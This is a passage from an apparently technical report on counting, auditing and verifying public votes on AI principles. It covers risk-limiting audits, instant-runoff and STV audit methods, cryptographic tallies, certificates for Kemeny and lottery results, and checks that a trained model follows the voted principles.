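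The case supports complicated rules in one respect, because outsiders found the error and the court corrected it. The outsiders could not have found it from the published round totals, which were consistent with the wrong setting. Mistakes also happen outside ranked voting. The FairVote author mentions errors on ballots in three other Californian counties that year.

But a complicated rule also made the mistake possible. Plurality voting has no setting for handling second choices and no early elimination that a few dozen votes could reverse. RCVis' *Oakland 2022 District 4 School Director* (2022) gives Resnick 9,954 first-round votes, Manigo 8,153 and Hutchinson 8,112. Resnick would have won under plurality with or without the missing ballots, but loses to Hutchinson head to head. Preventing such outcomes is a main reason for using a more complicated rule.

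The correction also depended on a group with suitable software and a reason to check the count. FairVote and its partner, the California Ranked Choice Voting Coalition, wanted ranked choice voting to work well. A vote on AI principles might not attract a group with the same skills and motivation.

Summable rules can have similar faults. Suppose 40 people rank privacy but not truthfulness, 35 rank truthfulness above privacy, and 25 rank neither. If the developer's rule places unranked principles below ranked ones, privacy beats truthfulness by 40 to 35. If a wrong setting makes the program count only people who ranked both principles, truthfulness wins by 35 to 0. The mistake would already be in every local matrix, so outsiders who added the matrices would get the same wrong result. They would need the ballots to discover the mistake. With 200 principles, most people would probably leave many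 unranked, so this setting could affect thousands of pairs.

### Complicated rules in long use

Supporters of complicated rules can reply that voters have accepted them for generations. According to Wikipedia, Australia has used ranked voting since 1918 and the single transferable vote for upper-house elections since 1949. The single transferable vote extends instant-runoff voting to several seats and also transfers winners' surplus votes, often as fractions, so hardly any voter could repeat the count by hand.

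This history is good evidence that losers will accept some results they cannot check personally. They may be satisfied if someone they trust, such as a party observer, can check the result. Hutchinson did not find the error in Oakland himself. If a check by a trusted expert is enough, the developer has to publish the data and the exact rule, but the rule doesn't have to be simple. The German court took a stricter view in 2009, when it refused to let checks by specialists replace checks by citizens.

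Long acceptance does not show that the counts were correct, however. Alameda County had used the right setting for years before 2022, and voters' familiarity with the system did not help them notice when the setting changed. Acceptance may also depend on institutions that an AI developer lacks. In Oakland, a court could replace the certified winner, but people who lose a vote on AI principles could appeal only to the developer, unless it set up an independent body.

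A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the complete rule before the vote, including how it treats ties and unranked principles. It can add a small set of example ballots with the correct result, similar to the model calculations published by Germany's Federal Returning Officer. Outsiders could then test their own programs and the developer's on the same examples. In Oakland, a test with enough blank first choices to change the order of elimination could have exposed the wrong setting before anyone voted.

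## Auditing an outcome with a random sample of ballots

Auditors can often confirm the winner of a vote among ten million people by reading a few hundred randomly chosen paper ballots. The number of ballots they need depends mainly on how close the result was and hardly at all on how many people voted. Under some voting rules, the votes are easy to count, but working out what an audit has to check can be computationally very hard.

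### What the risk limit guarantees

In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported outcome is right or have counted every ballot by hand. The outcome is who won, not the exact totals. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. Lindeman and Stark (2012) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that the limit holds whatever caused the error, including faulty software, a wrong setting or fraud.

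The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit fails to correct a wrong reported outcome, not the overall chance that the final winner is wrong. If one reported outcome in 100 is wrong, audits with a 5 per cent limit leave at most one outcome in 2,000 wrong on average. An audit cannot overturn a correct outcome, because only an accurate full hand count can change the result.

### The steps of an audit

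Suppose ten million people choose between truthfulness and privacy on paper ballots, and the developer reports that truthfulness won by 55 to 45. (An online vote has no paper to check, which is a separate problem.)

The auditors first need good evidence that the stored ballots are complete and unaltered. Lindeman and Stark warn that without it, the audit "might be mere theater". They prefer hand-marked ballots to machine printouts, because voters may not read a printout.

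The auditors also need a manifest, which lists the batches of stored ballots and the number of ballots in each. After the developer publishes the manifest and the results, the auditors choose a random seed in public, for example by rolling dice. A program turns the seed into a list of ballots to draw, such as the 412th ballot in batch 7,305. Anyone can check the list by running the same program with the same seed. A person who tampered with ballots before the auditors chose the seed could not have known which ones they would draw.

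The auditors then keep a running score that starts at 1. Each ballot for truthfulness multiplies it by 1.1, which is twice the reported share of 55 per cent, and each ballot for privacy multiplies it by 0.9. With a 5 per cent risk limit, they stop and confirm the outcome if the score reaches 20.

If the vote was really a tie, the score is equally likely to rise or fall by a tenth, so on average it stays the same. If privacy really won, the score falls on average. Ek, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections*, compare such a score to the fortune of a gambler who never bets at favourable odds and never goes into debt. Such a gambler, starting with $1, has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The auditors can therefore look at the score after every ballot without raising the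 risk.

If the score stays low, they keep drawing ballots and can switch to a full hand count at any time.

### How many ballots the auditors need

The procedure above is ballot polling, which uses the reported result but no electronic records of individual ballots. If truthfulness really has 55 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

per ballot. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3, so the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. Write μ for the winner's lead, here 10 per cent. (In a two-way vote, the lead is twice the margin of victory, because changing one vote reduces it by two.) The growth per ballot is about μ²/2, so the average sample is about

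2 × ln(1/0.05) / μ² ≈ 6/μ²

A comparison audit needs far fewer ballots. The auditors draw ballots and compare each one with its electronic cast vote record. If the records give truthfulness a lead of μ but it lost or tied, at least a fraction μ/2 of the records must be wrong. The chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding a wrong record is then at most (1 − μ/2)^n, which falls below 5 per cent at about 6/μ ballots, or about 600 ballots for a 1 per cent lead.

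Lindeman and Stark's rule for comparison audits also allows for some errors. If the sample contains no errors, the rule requires 4.8/μ ballots at a 10 per cent risk limit. The same formula gives about 6.2/μ at a 5 per cent limit.

| Winner's lead | Ballot polling | Comparison, with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 5% | 2,400 | 124 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.1% | 6 million | 6,200 |

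Errors in the records increase these sample sizes. At a 1 per cent lead, a record that wrongly turned a blank ballot into a vote for the winner adds about 140 ballots to the sample, and one that turned a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner adds about 700. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites an online calculator that gives about 1,200 ballots for a 1 per cent lead, presumably because it allows for such errors.

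Neither formula includes the number of voters. In the 2008 presidential election, Barack Obama won 61.1 per cent of 13.7 million ballots in California. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed this at a 10 per cent risk limit by polling about 97 ballots. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2026) simulated audits that compare ballots with records. With a margin of victory of 1 per cent and no errors, the audits examined an average of 308 ballots in an election with 10,000 ballots and 312 in one with 100,000.

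### Work that grows with the number of voters

Even a small sample can take a long time to prepare for. Fuller and colleagues explain that officials usually handle every ballot to make a manifest, because errors in the manifest about as large as the winner's lead can invalidate the audit. In their model, making the manifest takes 95 to 99 per cent of the total audit time in large American states when margins are moderate.

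One proposed method is faster. Officials first weigh or measure each batch to estimate its size to within about 10 per cent, which rules out large errors in the voting machines' figures. They then count a random selection of batches by hand. If those counts match the machines' figures, the remaining errors are very probably too small to matter. By the model's estimate, for California at a 3 per cent lead, this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster and a polling audit 27 times faster.

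Finding the right ballot is also difficult. Machines where voters insert their own ballots drop them into a bin in random order to protect privacy, so officials must search half a batch on average to find one. They often avoid this by recounting whole batches. In Connecticut, that would mean reading more than 500,000 ballots if the winner led by 1 per cent.

Fuller and colleagues suggest drawing a paper ballot at random, reading the identifier that the machine printed on it, and looking up its record. An attacker could defeat this by giving many ballots the same identifier. Other records would then match no ballot, so the auditors would never check them. The auditors therefore also look for duplicates, which requires a sample that grows with the square root of the number of ballots. With Connecticut's 1.7 million ballots and a 1 per cent lead, the method still needs 55 per cent fewer ballots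 than ballot polling.

About fifteen American states now require or authorise risk-limiting audits, according to Ek and colleagues' 2026 paper.

### Many principles and one sample

Suppose people approve any number of the 200 principles and the developer adopts the 75 with the most approvals. The outcome is correct if each of the 75 adopted principles really got more approvals than each of the 125 rejected ones, which makes 9,375 claims. The auditors can test all the claims with the same sample and stop when they have confirmed every one at the 5 per cent limit. Testing many claims does not raise the overall risk, because if the outcome is wrong, at least one claim is false, and the chance of confirming that claim is at most 5 per cent. The smallest lead, usually the one between 75th and 76th place, determines how many ballots the auditors need.

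Borda works in a similar way. In the earlier example of a close result, the winner's average lead was half a place out of a possible 199, or 0.25 per cent, so a comparison audit takes about 2,500 ballots. Finding the same winner by sampling opinions would take more than seven million people under the earlier formula. The audit needs a much smaller sample because everyone has already voted and it only checks that the records are right.

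### Reducing an instant-runoff count to a few claims

An instant-runoff count goes through many rounds, and the obvious way to audit it is to check each elimination. This can require a full hand count because of a close contest that has no effect on the winner. Suppose 100 people rank four principles:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | truthfulness, privacy, friendliness, brevity |
| 34 | privacy, truthfulness, friendliness, brevity |
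| 13 | friendliness, brevity, privacy, truthfulness |
| 13 | brevity, friendliness, truthfulness, privacy |

Friendliness and brevity tie for last place with 13 votes each. Whichever drops out first, its votes go to the other, which drops out next with 26. Truthfulness then beats privacy by 53 to 47. No sample could confirm whether friendliness or brevity should drop out first, but the auditors do not need to know because truthfulness wins either way.

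Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, developed a method that looks for claims which together rule out every elimination order with a different winner. Four principles have 18 such orders, and here three claims are enough:

- Truthfulness has more first choices (40) than there are ballots that rank friendliness above it (26). Friendliness can therefore never overtake truthfulness, and no order in which truthfulness drops out before friendliness is possible.
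- The same is true of brevity, which also has 26 ballots that rank it above truthfulness.
- Truthfulness beats privacy when only those two remain.

The first two claims mean that neither friendliness nor brevity could win, and that privacy could win only by beating truthfulness in the last round. The third claim rules that out. The smallest lead among the three claims is 6 per cent, so the audit needs about 100 ballots if it uses ballot comparison, or about 1,700 if it uses ballot polling.

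RAIRE uses the cast vote records to choose the claims that should need the smallest sample to check. In 2024, Ek and colleagues tested polling audits on real elections and found that audits using RAIRE's claims needed about as many ballots as an audit of a two-way vote with the same margin of victory. Auditing an Australian contest with a margin of 10.1 per cent required 143 ballots on average, while auditing one with a margin of 0.44 per cent required about 27,000 of its 47,000 ballots.

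### Choosing the claims during the audit

RAIRE can choose claims that are hard to confirm if the records are wrong. In one test, Ek and colleagues altered the records of an Australian election so that the order of elimination was wrong but the winner was right. RAIRE's average sample rose from 5,626 ballots to about 45,000, nearly all the ballots in the election. A second method, AWAIRE, avoids this problem because it does not have to choose the claims in advance. It keeps a score for each claim and uses the sampled ballots to identify the claims that are easiest to confirm. Without using the records, it needed about 6,500 ballots however the researchers altered them, as long as the reported winner was right.

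The original version of AWAIRE considered every elimination order with a different winner. With *k* candidates there are

k! − (k − 1)!

such orders, which is 600 for six candidates and 35,280 for eight. That made it impractical for more than six candidates.

The new version groups the orders by how they end. It starts with one group for each candidate other than the reported winner, containing every order in which that candidate wins. If the sample rules out a whole group, the program doesn't have to examine the orders in it separately. Otherwise, it splits the group by who came second, then by who came third, and so on. It also uses claims like the first one above, which can rule out many orders at once, and stops testing claims that appear false based on the sample.

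These changes made it possible to audit the 2013 election for mayor of Minneapolis, which had 36 candidates and 4 × 10^41 orders with a different winner. In simulated audits, the program had to rule out an average of 170 to 3,500 groups by the end, depending on its settings. Ek and colleagues also ran audits with 55 candidates by adding fictitious ones who received no votes.

Two real elections with only 11 candidates left over 5,000 groups on average, more than the Minneapolis election did. The pattern of votes can therefore matter more than the number of candidates. Ek and colleagues did not test a case like 200 principles with substantial support for each, where the program might have to split far more groups.

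### Rules based on majorities

The audit is much simpler if there is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats every other one head-to-head. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2023) points out that auditors then only have to confirm that the winner beats each rival, which means checking 199 claims if there are 200 principles. This works for every voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, including Kemeny.

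Confirming a full ranking is harder. If the majorities contain no cycle, the auditors can test all 19,900 of them, but some are likely to be extremely close. If the leads were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the smallest would be about 0.005 per cent, or 500 votes out of ten million. A comparison audit would then need to check more than 120,000 ballots, each ranking 200 principles. The developer can avoid most of this work by auditing only the parts of the ranking that affect its decisions.

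If the majorities form a cycle, the auditors also have to compare their sizes. In the earlier example with 100 people, truthfulness beat privacy by 20 votes, privacy beat friendliness by 18, and friendliness beat truthfulness by 16. Ranked pairs accepts the first two victories and elects truthfulness. To confirm this, the auditors have to show that truthfulness really beat privacy and that both accepted victories were larger than friendliness's victory over truthfulness.

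It is hard to confirm that the majority of 18 is larger than the majority of 16. One ballot can change the difference between two majorities by up to four votes, so a gap of two votes in 100 is as hard to confirm as a 1 per cent lead in a two-way vote. If 100,000 people held each of the 100 rankings, a comparison audit would need about 620 ballots to confirm this gap, but only 31 to confirm that truthfulness beat privacy.

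Blom and colleagues found that ranked-pairs audits usually needed about as many ballots as instant-runoff audits when there was a Condorcet winner. In elections without one, RAIRE often failed to finish its search for claims, and ranked pairs was easier to audit. Blom and colleagues judged audits of the Kemeny rule generally impractical. The direct way to audit a Kemeny result when there is a cycle is to show that the reported ranking has fewer disagreements with the ballots than every ranking with a different winner, but there are far too many such rankings to test one by one.

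### Several seats and fractional votes

The single transferable vote, which fills several seats, is even harder to audit. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, and any surplus passes to the voters' next choices. Suppose the quota is 300 and privacy receives 400 votes. All 400 ballots move on, but each counts for only (400 − 300)/400, or 0.25 of a vote. If privacy really had 410 votes, each ballot should have counted for about 0.27, and this difference can affect every later round.

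Blom, Ek and colleagues (2025), in *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections*, handle this by setting upper and lower limits on the value of the transferred ballots. They then test whether the lowest total that a winner could have is above the highest total that a loser could have. They applied the method to the records of 513 Scottish council elections with a 5 per cent risk limit and a maximum expected sample of 2,500 ballots:

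| Winners an audit could confirm | Three seats (252 elections) | Four seats (261 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 32% |
| All but one | 29% | 30% |
| At least one, but fewer than that | 11% | 36% |
| None | 2% | 2% |

A partial audit may be useful if only the last seat is in doubt. But the method requires at least one candidate to reach the quota in the first round, which happened in each of these elections. The limit of 2,500 was also generous for elections averaging just under 5,500 ballots.

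A newer approach, from *STV Audit Graphs* (Heitzmann 2026), maps the ways a count could proceed. It starts with the first round and adds every next step that could follow if the totals were wrong by up to a chosen number of votes, then repeats this for each new round. If every path on the map leads to the same winners, the auditors only have to confirm that the true count follows one of those paths.

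In a 2024 city council election in Portland, Oregon, two candidates tied for last place in the sixth round. It did not matter which was eliminated first, because the other was certain to be eliminated soon afterwards. In simulations, Heitzmann could audit this election with 711 of its 42,678 ballots. He also simulated audits of Australian Senate elections, which fill six seats in each state. The audit for Victoria, which had 65 candidates and 4.1 million ballots, required about 20,500 ballots, while the one for Western Australia required 108,000, or 7 per cent of that state's ballots.

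These results rely on a statistical approximation, so the 5 per cent risk limit is also approximate. A second test without this approximation succeeded in only 8 of the 26 elections in the study. Heitzmann made the tests difficult by introducing errors into 2 per cent of the records, at least ten times the usual rate in real elections.

Auditors cannot check some elections without a full count because the voting rule makes the outcome unstable. Heitzmann (2026), in *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections*, describes a 2012 Scottish council election where Henry Anderson reached the quota by 0.37 of a vote. If he had just missed it, he would have won his seat a round later and passed on more votes to Wilma Lumsden, who would have won the third seat instead of Alan Jack. The Meek version of the single transferable vote keeps updating the value of transferred votes, so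 the timing of when a candidate reaches the quota matters much less. Under that version, Lumsden wins by about 47 votes, and auditors could confirm the result with a sample.

### When checking is harder than counting

A computer can complete an instant-runoff count quickly, but finding the margin of victory is NP-hard. The gap in the last round is not always the margin. In an example by Ek and colleagues (2026), Dee beats Ali by 30 votes to 26 in the last round, so two ballots would have to change to alter that result. But in the first round, Cal drops out with nine votes to Bob's ten. If one of Bob's supporters had put Cal first, Bob would have dropped out instead, and Ali would have won.

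Programs can usually find the margin in practice. For a 2024 paper, Ek and colleagues computed it for 109 of 110 real instant-runoff elections. The exception was the 2021 Minneapolis mayoral election, which had 19 candidates and was still unsolved after the program had run for a week. For the single transferable vote, it is NP-hard even to decide whether changing one ballot could alter the winners.

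Auditors do not need the exact margin if they know that it is at least a certain size. Ek and colleagues' 2026 method draws ballots and tests whether the number of wrong records is below that minimum. If it is, the errors cannot have changed the outcome. The method works for any rule for which a program can find a useful minimum margin, and it is easier to explain than RAIRE or AWAIRE. In simulations of five Scottish elections with three or four seats, it needed 47 to 168 ballots when the records contained no errors.

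The disadvantage is that the method treats every error as if it helped the reported winners. With 100,000 ballots and a minimum margin of 1 per cent, it required checking an average of 483 ballots when one record in 1,000 was wrong. When one in 100 was wrong, it required checking about 95,000, even if most of the errors were harmless.

For instant-runoff voting and the single transferable vote, computational limits therefore constrain auditing the result more than counting the votes. A program might never find a usable set of claims or a minimum margin, and the auditors would then have to count every ballot by hand. Just reading ten million rankings at one minute each would take about 170,000 hours. An approval vote on 200 principles avoids the problem because the auditors can read the smallest lead directly from the totals.

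## Checking an outcome that an AI system computed

An outsider can often check a result much faster than the developer computed it, if the developer publishes suitable evidence with it. In a vote on 200 principles, an outsider may want to confirm four things:

- The inputs are genuine and complete.
- The developer applied the announced rule to them.
- Any step that a language model performed gives the same result when someone repeats it.
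- The trained system behaves as the outcome requires.

The opinions collected, the count of those opinions, and the training of the model each need a separate check, because a program can correctly count forged opinions, and a developer can badly train a model on principles that people really chose.

### Inputs without paper

Auditors can check records against paper ballots, but an online vote needs a substitute. The developer can publish every submission in encrypted form and give each participant a receipt that identifies theirs. If the developer drops 1 per cent of the submissions and 1,000 randomly chosen participants look for their own, the chance that all of them find theirs is about one in 23,000. This check does not expose submissions from fake accounts, so the developer still has to check identities.

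A participant's device could also encrypt the wrong answers. In a test named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, the device encrypts the answers before the participant decides whether to submit them or make the device reveal what it encrypted. Revealed answers do not count, so the participant has to enter them again. A device programmed to cheat cannot predict what the participant will choose.

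### A certificate for a lottery

A certificate is evidence that lets someone confirm a result without repeating the computation. For a maximal lottery, the probabilities are the certificate. An outsider can check them by taking each rival in turn, multiplying every alternative's probability by its margin over that rival, and adding the products. The lottery is maximal if no total is negative.

In the earlier example with 100 people, truthfulness beat privacy by 20 votes, privacy beat friendliness by 18, and friendliness beat truthfulness by 16. The lottery gives truthfulness a probability of 18/54, privacy 16/54 and friendliness 20/54.

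| Rival | Total |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | (16/54) × (−20) + (20/54) × 16 = 0 |
| Privacy | (18/54) × 20 + (20/54) × (−18) = 0 |
| Friendliness | (18/54) × (−16) + (16/54) × 18 = 0 |

If the developer instead claimed that all three had equal chances, the total against truthfulness would be about −1.3, and the claim would fail. The rounded probabilities of 33, 30 and 37 per cent also fail, though only narrowly, so the developer should publish exact fractions.

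For 200 principles, the outsider has to calculate 200 sums of 200 products each, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The check is the same whether the probabilities came from a solver, an AI system or a guess. The developer also has to draw the winning principle in public, for example with dice, as auditors do when they choose ballots.

### Proving that a Kemeny ranking is the best

Under the Kemeny rule, it may be hard to prove that a ranking is optimal, though anyone who has a better ranking can quickly show that it isn't. Madarasi shows that checking whether a ranking is optimal is coNP-complete even with three people. Some optimal rankings therefore have no short proof that they are optimal, unless every problem whose "no" answers have short proofs also has short proofs for its "yes" answers, which most researchers doubt.

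If the developer announces only the winner, a false claim can be hard to refute. Suppose it says that truthfulness comes first under Kemeny. Finding a better ranking than the developer's would not refute this, because the better ranking may also put truthfulness first. Madarasi shows that deciding whether an alternative is a Kemeny winner is one of the hardest problems in a class that probably lacks short proofs for either answer.

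These results concern the worst case, and a particular profile may have a very short proof that a ranking is optimal. In the example with 100 people, every ranking must contradict at least one majority in the cycle, and the smallest majority has a margin of 16. The proposed ranking contradicts only that one, so no ranking can do better.

When cycles overlap, the certificate can give each cycle a weight. Take the earlier example with four principles, where privacy beat truthfulness by 20 votes. Truthfulness beat both friendliness and brevity by 22, and each of those beat privacy by 16. This makes two cycles:

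- Privacy beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats friendliness, and friendliness beats privacy.
- Privacy beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats brevity, and brevity beats privacy.

The developer gives each cycle a weight of 10. The outsider checks that, for each majority, the cycles containing it have a total weight no greater than its margin. Privacy's victory over truthfulness is in both cycles, and their total weight of 20 equals its margin. Every ranking contradicts at least one majority in each cycle, so the margins it contradicts add up to at least 20, the total weight of the cycles. The margins that the Kemeny ranking contradicts add up to exactly 20, which proves that it is optimal.

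A solver can derive such weights from the linear programme it solves at the start of its search. For some profiles, however, even the best weights leave a gap between the lower bound and the best known ranking. If the bound is 98 contradictions and the ranking has 100, the solver has to close the gap by trying both orders of some pairs. The certificate then needs a bound for every branch of that search, which can make it extremely long.

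### A daily election with cheap checks

Polkadot, a blockchain network, already separates heavy computation from a check that takes less computation. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, and the computers that add to Polkadot's record are called validators. People who hold the network's tokens elect the validators daily. Each voter approves up to 16 candidates, and votes count in proportion to the voter's tokens. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (Boehmer, Brill and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 496 of these elections, each with 18,202 to 48,025 voters and about 1,000 candidates for 297 places.

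Polkadot used a proportional rule called sequential Phragmén. Voters earn imaginary money at a steady rate proportional to their tokens. When a candidate's supporters together have one unit, the candidate wins a place and those supporters' money returns to zero. The process continues until every place is full.

If every validator had to compute the result, this could delay the network, which adds a block of data every six seconds. The Polkadot Wiki explains that "off-chain workers" therefore do the computation separately and submit the winners. Parity Technologies' *Multi phase, offchain election provider pallet*, the documentation for one version of the election software, describes the check. Each submission comes with a deposit, a claimed score and a list of which voters support which winners. Starting with the highest claimed score, the network confirms that

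- the number of winners is right
- voters really approved the winners they are listed as supporting
- the score is correct.

Submitters lose their deposit if their submission fails. The first submitter to pass earns a reward, and the network returns the deposits for the remaining submissions, which it does not check.

The check shows that the submission is valid, but not that anyone used sequential Phragmén to produce it, and an outsider could hardly tell from the winners. Boehmer, Brill and colleagues found that when sequential Phragmén and a similar rule, Phragmms, each selected 300 validators, the two sets had an average of 288 in common. Even simple approval voting selected about 263 of the same validators as sequential Phragmén.

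Parity Technologies' *The Verifier Pallet* describes a newer version that can spread the check over several blocks and require a minimum score. It does not list proportionality among its checks either. According to Parity's older documentation, checking proportionality on the blockchain takes a lot of computation, but disproving it takes little. The documentation proposes a period in which anyone could challenge a result. A developer using Kemeny could similarly offer a prize for a better ranking. If nobody claimed it, that would be some evidence, but not proof, that the ranking was optimal.

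### Choosing a rule that produces its own proof

*A verifiably secure and proportional committee election rule* (Cevallos and Stewart, 2020) presents Phragmms, a rule designed so that the network could check more. One of its guarantees is proportional justified representation. In the running example, each of the 75 places corresponds to 133,333 people. Under this guarantee, if 400,000 people all approve the same three principles, the adopted set must include at least three principles that are each approved by at least one of them.

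Deciding whether an arbitrary set meets this condition is coNP-complete. But Phragmms also divides each person's vote among the winners they approve, and this division serves as a certificate. The checker confirms that nobody's vote counts more than once and adds up the support for each winner. It then tests, roughly, whether simple transfers of votes could give any rejected candidate more support than the weakest winner. Any set that passes is guaranteed to meet the condition. Some sets that meet it fail the test, but those that Phragmms produces always pass.

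The time for this check grows only in proportion to the total length of the ballots. Cevallos and Stewart report that Polkadot could run the check for about 20,000 voters in one block, and estimate that it could do so for 200,000 voters in a minute using ten blocks. At that rate, the check would take 50 minutes for ten million people, on a network that keeps its workload low enough for ordinary home computers. Polkadot was considering the rule in 2023.

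More than one set of 75 principles may pass the test, so a developer could search for the passing set it likes best. To prevent this, the developer could accept submissions from anyone and adopt the one with the highest score, as Polkadot does.

### Proofs about votes that stay secret

The checks above need a public matrix or public ballots. If the data is hidden, an ordinary proof may reveal too much about it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) gives the example of a proof that shows a tally is correct but also links each ballot to its vote. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm a statement about hidden data without learning anything else about the data.

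Approval, Borda and pairwise rules suit secret counting because they need only sums. With homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine encrypted numbers into an encrypted total. Several trustees then jointly decrypt the total and prove that the decryption is correct, without opening any individual vote. Instant-runoff voting needs more than sums, and one solution is for several servers to shuffle the encrypted ballots in turn, each proving that it has not changed any. The trustees then decrypt the ballots without knowing who cast them.

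*MERGE* (2024), a design for voting in person at remote locations, gives timings for prototype software on one fast processor. The last column below scales these timings to ten million people.

| Step | Reported time | Ten million people |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 200 encrypted approvals per person | 0.22 milliseconds each | 5 days |
| Adding 19,900 encrypted pairwise answers per person | 0.22 milliseconds each | 507 days |
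| One round of shuffling, with its proof | 60 milliseconds per ballot | 7 days |
| Checking that proof | 80 milliseconds per ballot | 9 days |

A hundred processors could finish even the longest of these steps in about five days. The shuffling times are for the ballots in *MERGE*, and rankings of 200 principles might take longer to shuffle. Each pairwise ballot would also need a proof that its answers form a ranking, which would take more computation.

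Some systems hide the totals as well. *Kryvos*, by Huber, Küsters and colleagues, presents a system that can publish just the intended result, such as the winner, with a proof that it is correct. In *Autonomous Election Verification with Zeeperio* (Malhotra, 2026), the organiser submits a short proof to a program on the Ethereum blockchain that automatically rejects an incorrect tally. Hiding the totals protects people's privacy, but the losers cannot see how close they came, and researchers cannot test whether another rule would have changed the winner. Few citizens could check the cryptography themselves, so these systems would probably not meet the standard the German court set in 2009.

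### What a published ranking gives away

Almost every complete ranking of 200 principles would be unique, so removing names from published ballots does not make them anonymous. If knowing which of two principles a person ranked higher always ruled out half of the remaining people, 24 such answers would be enough to find that person's ranking among ten million. Real answers overlap in what they reveal and rarely split people evenly, so finding someone would usually take more than 24.

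Publishing totals for groups is safer but can still expose individual rankings. If the developer publishes a group's pairwise matrix before and after one person joins, subtracting the first from the second reveals that person's whole ranking. Adding random noise can prevent this, but one ranking affects 19,900 counts, so each count may need noise of several hundred votes. Noise of that size hardly affects a total of ten million, but it would obscure the counts for a group of 1,000. The noise also prevents outsiders from confirming the exact totals.

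Publishing rankings that a language model predicted creates another problem, because someone who commented only on privacy could find that the developer had published a guess about their views on 199 other principles.

### Repeating a language model's work

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable next token. One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model adds up huge quantities of rounded numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling.

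Such differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. If this happens at one token in 1,000, a 100-token principle has about a 10 per cent chance of coming out differently. Predicted votes are less sensitive, because a few random changes among ten million votes will not affect a clear result.

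The developer can make the calculations repeatable by fixing the order of addition, which usually makes them slower. Alternatively, a checker with a copy of the model can feed it the prompt and the published text together. The model then calculates the probability of every token in a single pass, which is faster than generating the text again. The checker confirms that each token was the most probable one, or close enough in probability that rounding could explain the difference.

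Outsiders can check predicted votes by repeating only a sample of the predictions. If truthfulness beats privacy by 55 to 45 per cent, someone would have to alter at least 500,000 of the ten million predicted votes to change the winner. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of all the predictions, so that it cannot change them later. Outsiders then choose 59 people at random and repeat the predictions for them. If enough predictions had been altered to change the winner, the sample would include at least one altered prediction 95 per cent of the time.

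Outsiders can rerun the computation only if they have the model, and many developers keep theirs secret. A developer could give an independent auditor access, or use secure hardware that signs a record of which model it ran. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a particular model produced the output without revealing the model, but creating the proof takes far more computing than running the model. None of these methods shows that the model predicted a person's vote accurately, which someone can check only by asking that person.

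### Whether the trained model follows the result

Even a perfect aggregation of people's preferences does not guarantee the right behaviour. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model can have good aggregation properties while the model that developers train with it lacks them. In the idealised version of standard training,

probability of a reply after training ∝ probability before training × e^(τ × reward)

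where τ controls how strongly training favours high rewards. The table applies this to the rewards from the earlier example with five people. It assumes that the untrained model gives the truthful reply 80 per cent of the time.

| Reply | Reward | Before training | After training, τ = 1 | After training, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1.55 | 10% | 14% | 74% |
| Truthfulness | 1.24 | 80% | 83% | 26% |
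| Friendliness | 0 | 10% | 3% | under 1% |

Privacy won the Borda count, and training increases its probability by the largest factor. But with τ at 1, the model still gives the truthful reply most of the time. The developer chose both τ and the starting model without a vote.

Outsiders therefore have to test the model itself. If human judges find no violation of a principle in its replies to 300 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model violates the principle in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies to such prompts. This assumes that the prompts resemble real use, that the judges agree on what the principle requires, and that the developer has not since changed the model.

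Developers have published only limited evidence of this kind. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the comparison model. This is evidence that the choice of list affected behaviour, but a general test of bias does not show whether the model follows each of the 75 principles. Outsiders can read OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec after its 2025 exercise, but they would have to compare models to find out whether behaviour changed too. *CoVal* tested how well people's criteria predicted their rankings of replies, but it did not test a model trained on those criteria.

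A more direct experiment would train two models in the same way, except that only one receives a principle that people voted for. Judges who do not know which model is which would compare the models' replies to prompts where the principle should make a difference. With 1,000 independent comparisons, researchers could estimate how often the model that received the principle follows it better than the other, to within about three percentage points.

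## Explaining an outcome to the people it binds

People who lost a vote can recount the ballots and still ask why the result should bind them. A developer can sometimes answer with a proof that every rule satisfying a few simple principles gives the same outcome. Programs that search for such proofs have handled only votes with about a dozen people and four alternatives. There is a faster method for the Borda rule, and its proofs hardly get longer as more people vote. With 200 principles, however, the proofs would probably have thousands of steps.

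### Principles that force an outcome

Suppose four people rank three principles:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | truthfulness | privacy | friendliness |
| Ben | privacy | friendliness | truthfulness |
| Cal | friendliness | truthfulness | privacy |
| Dee | truthfulness | privacy | friendliness |

Truthfulness beats privacy by three to one but only ties with friendliness, so the developer cannot defend choosing truthfulness on the grounds that a majority prefers it to each alternative.

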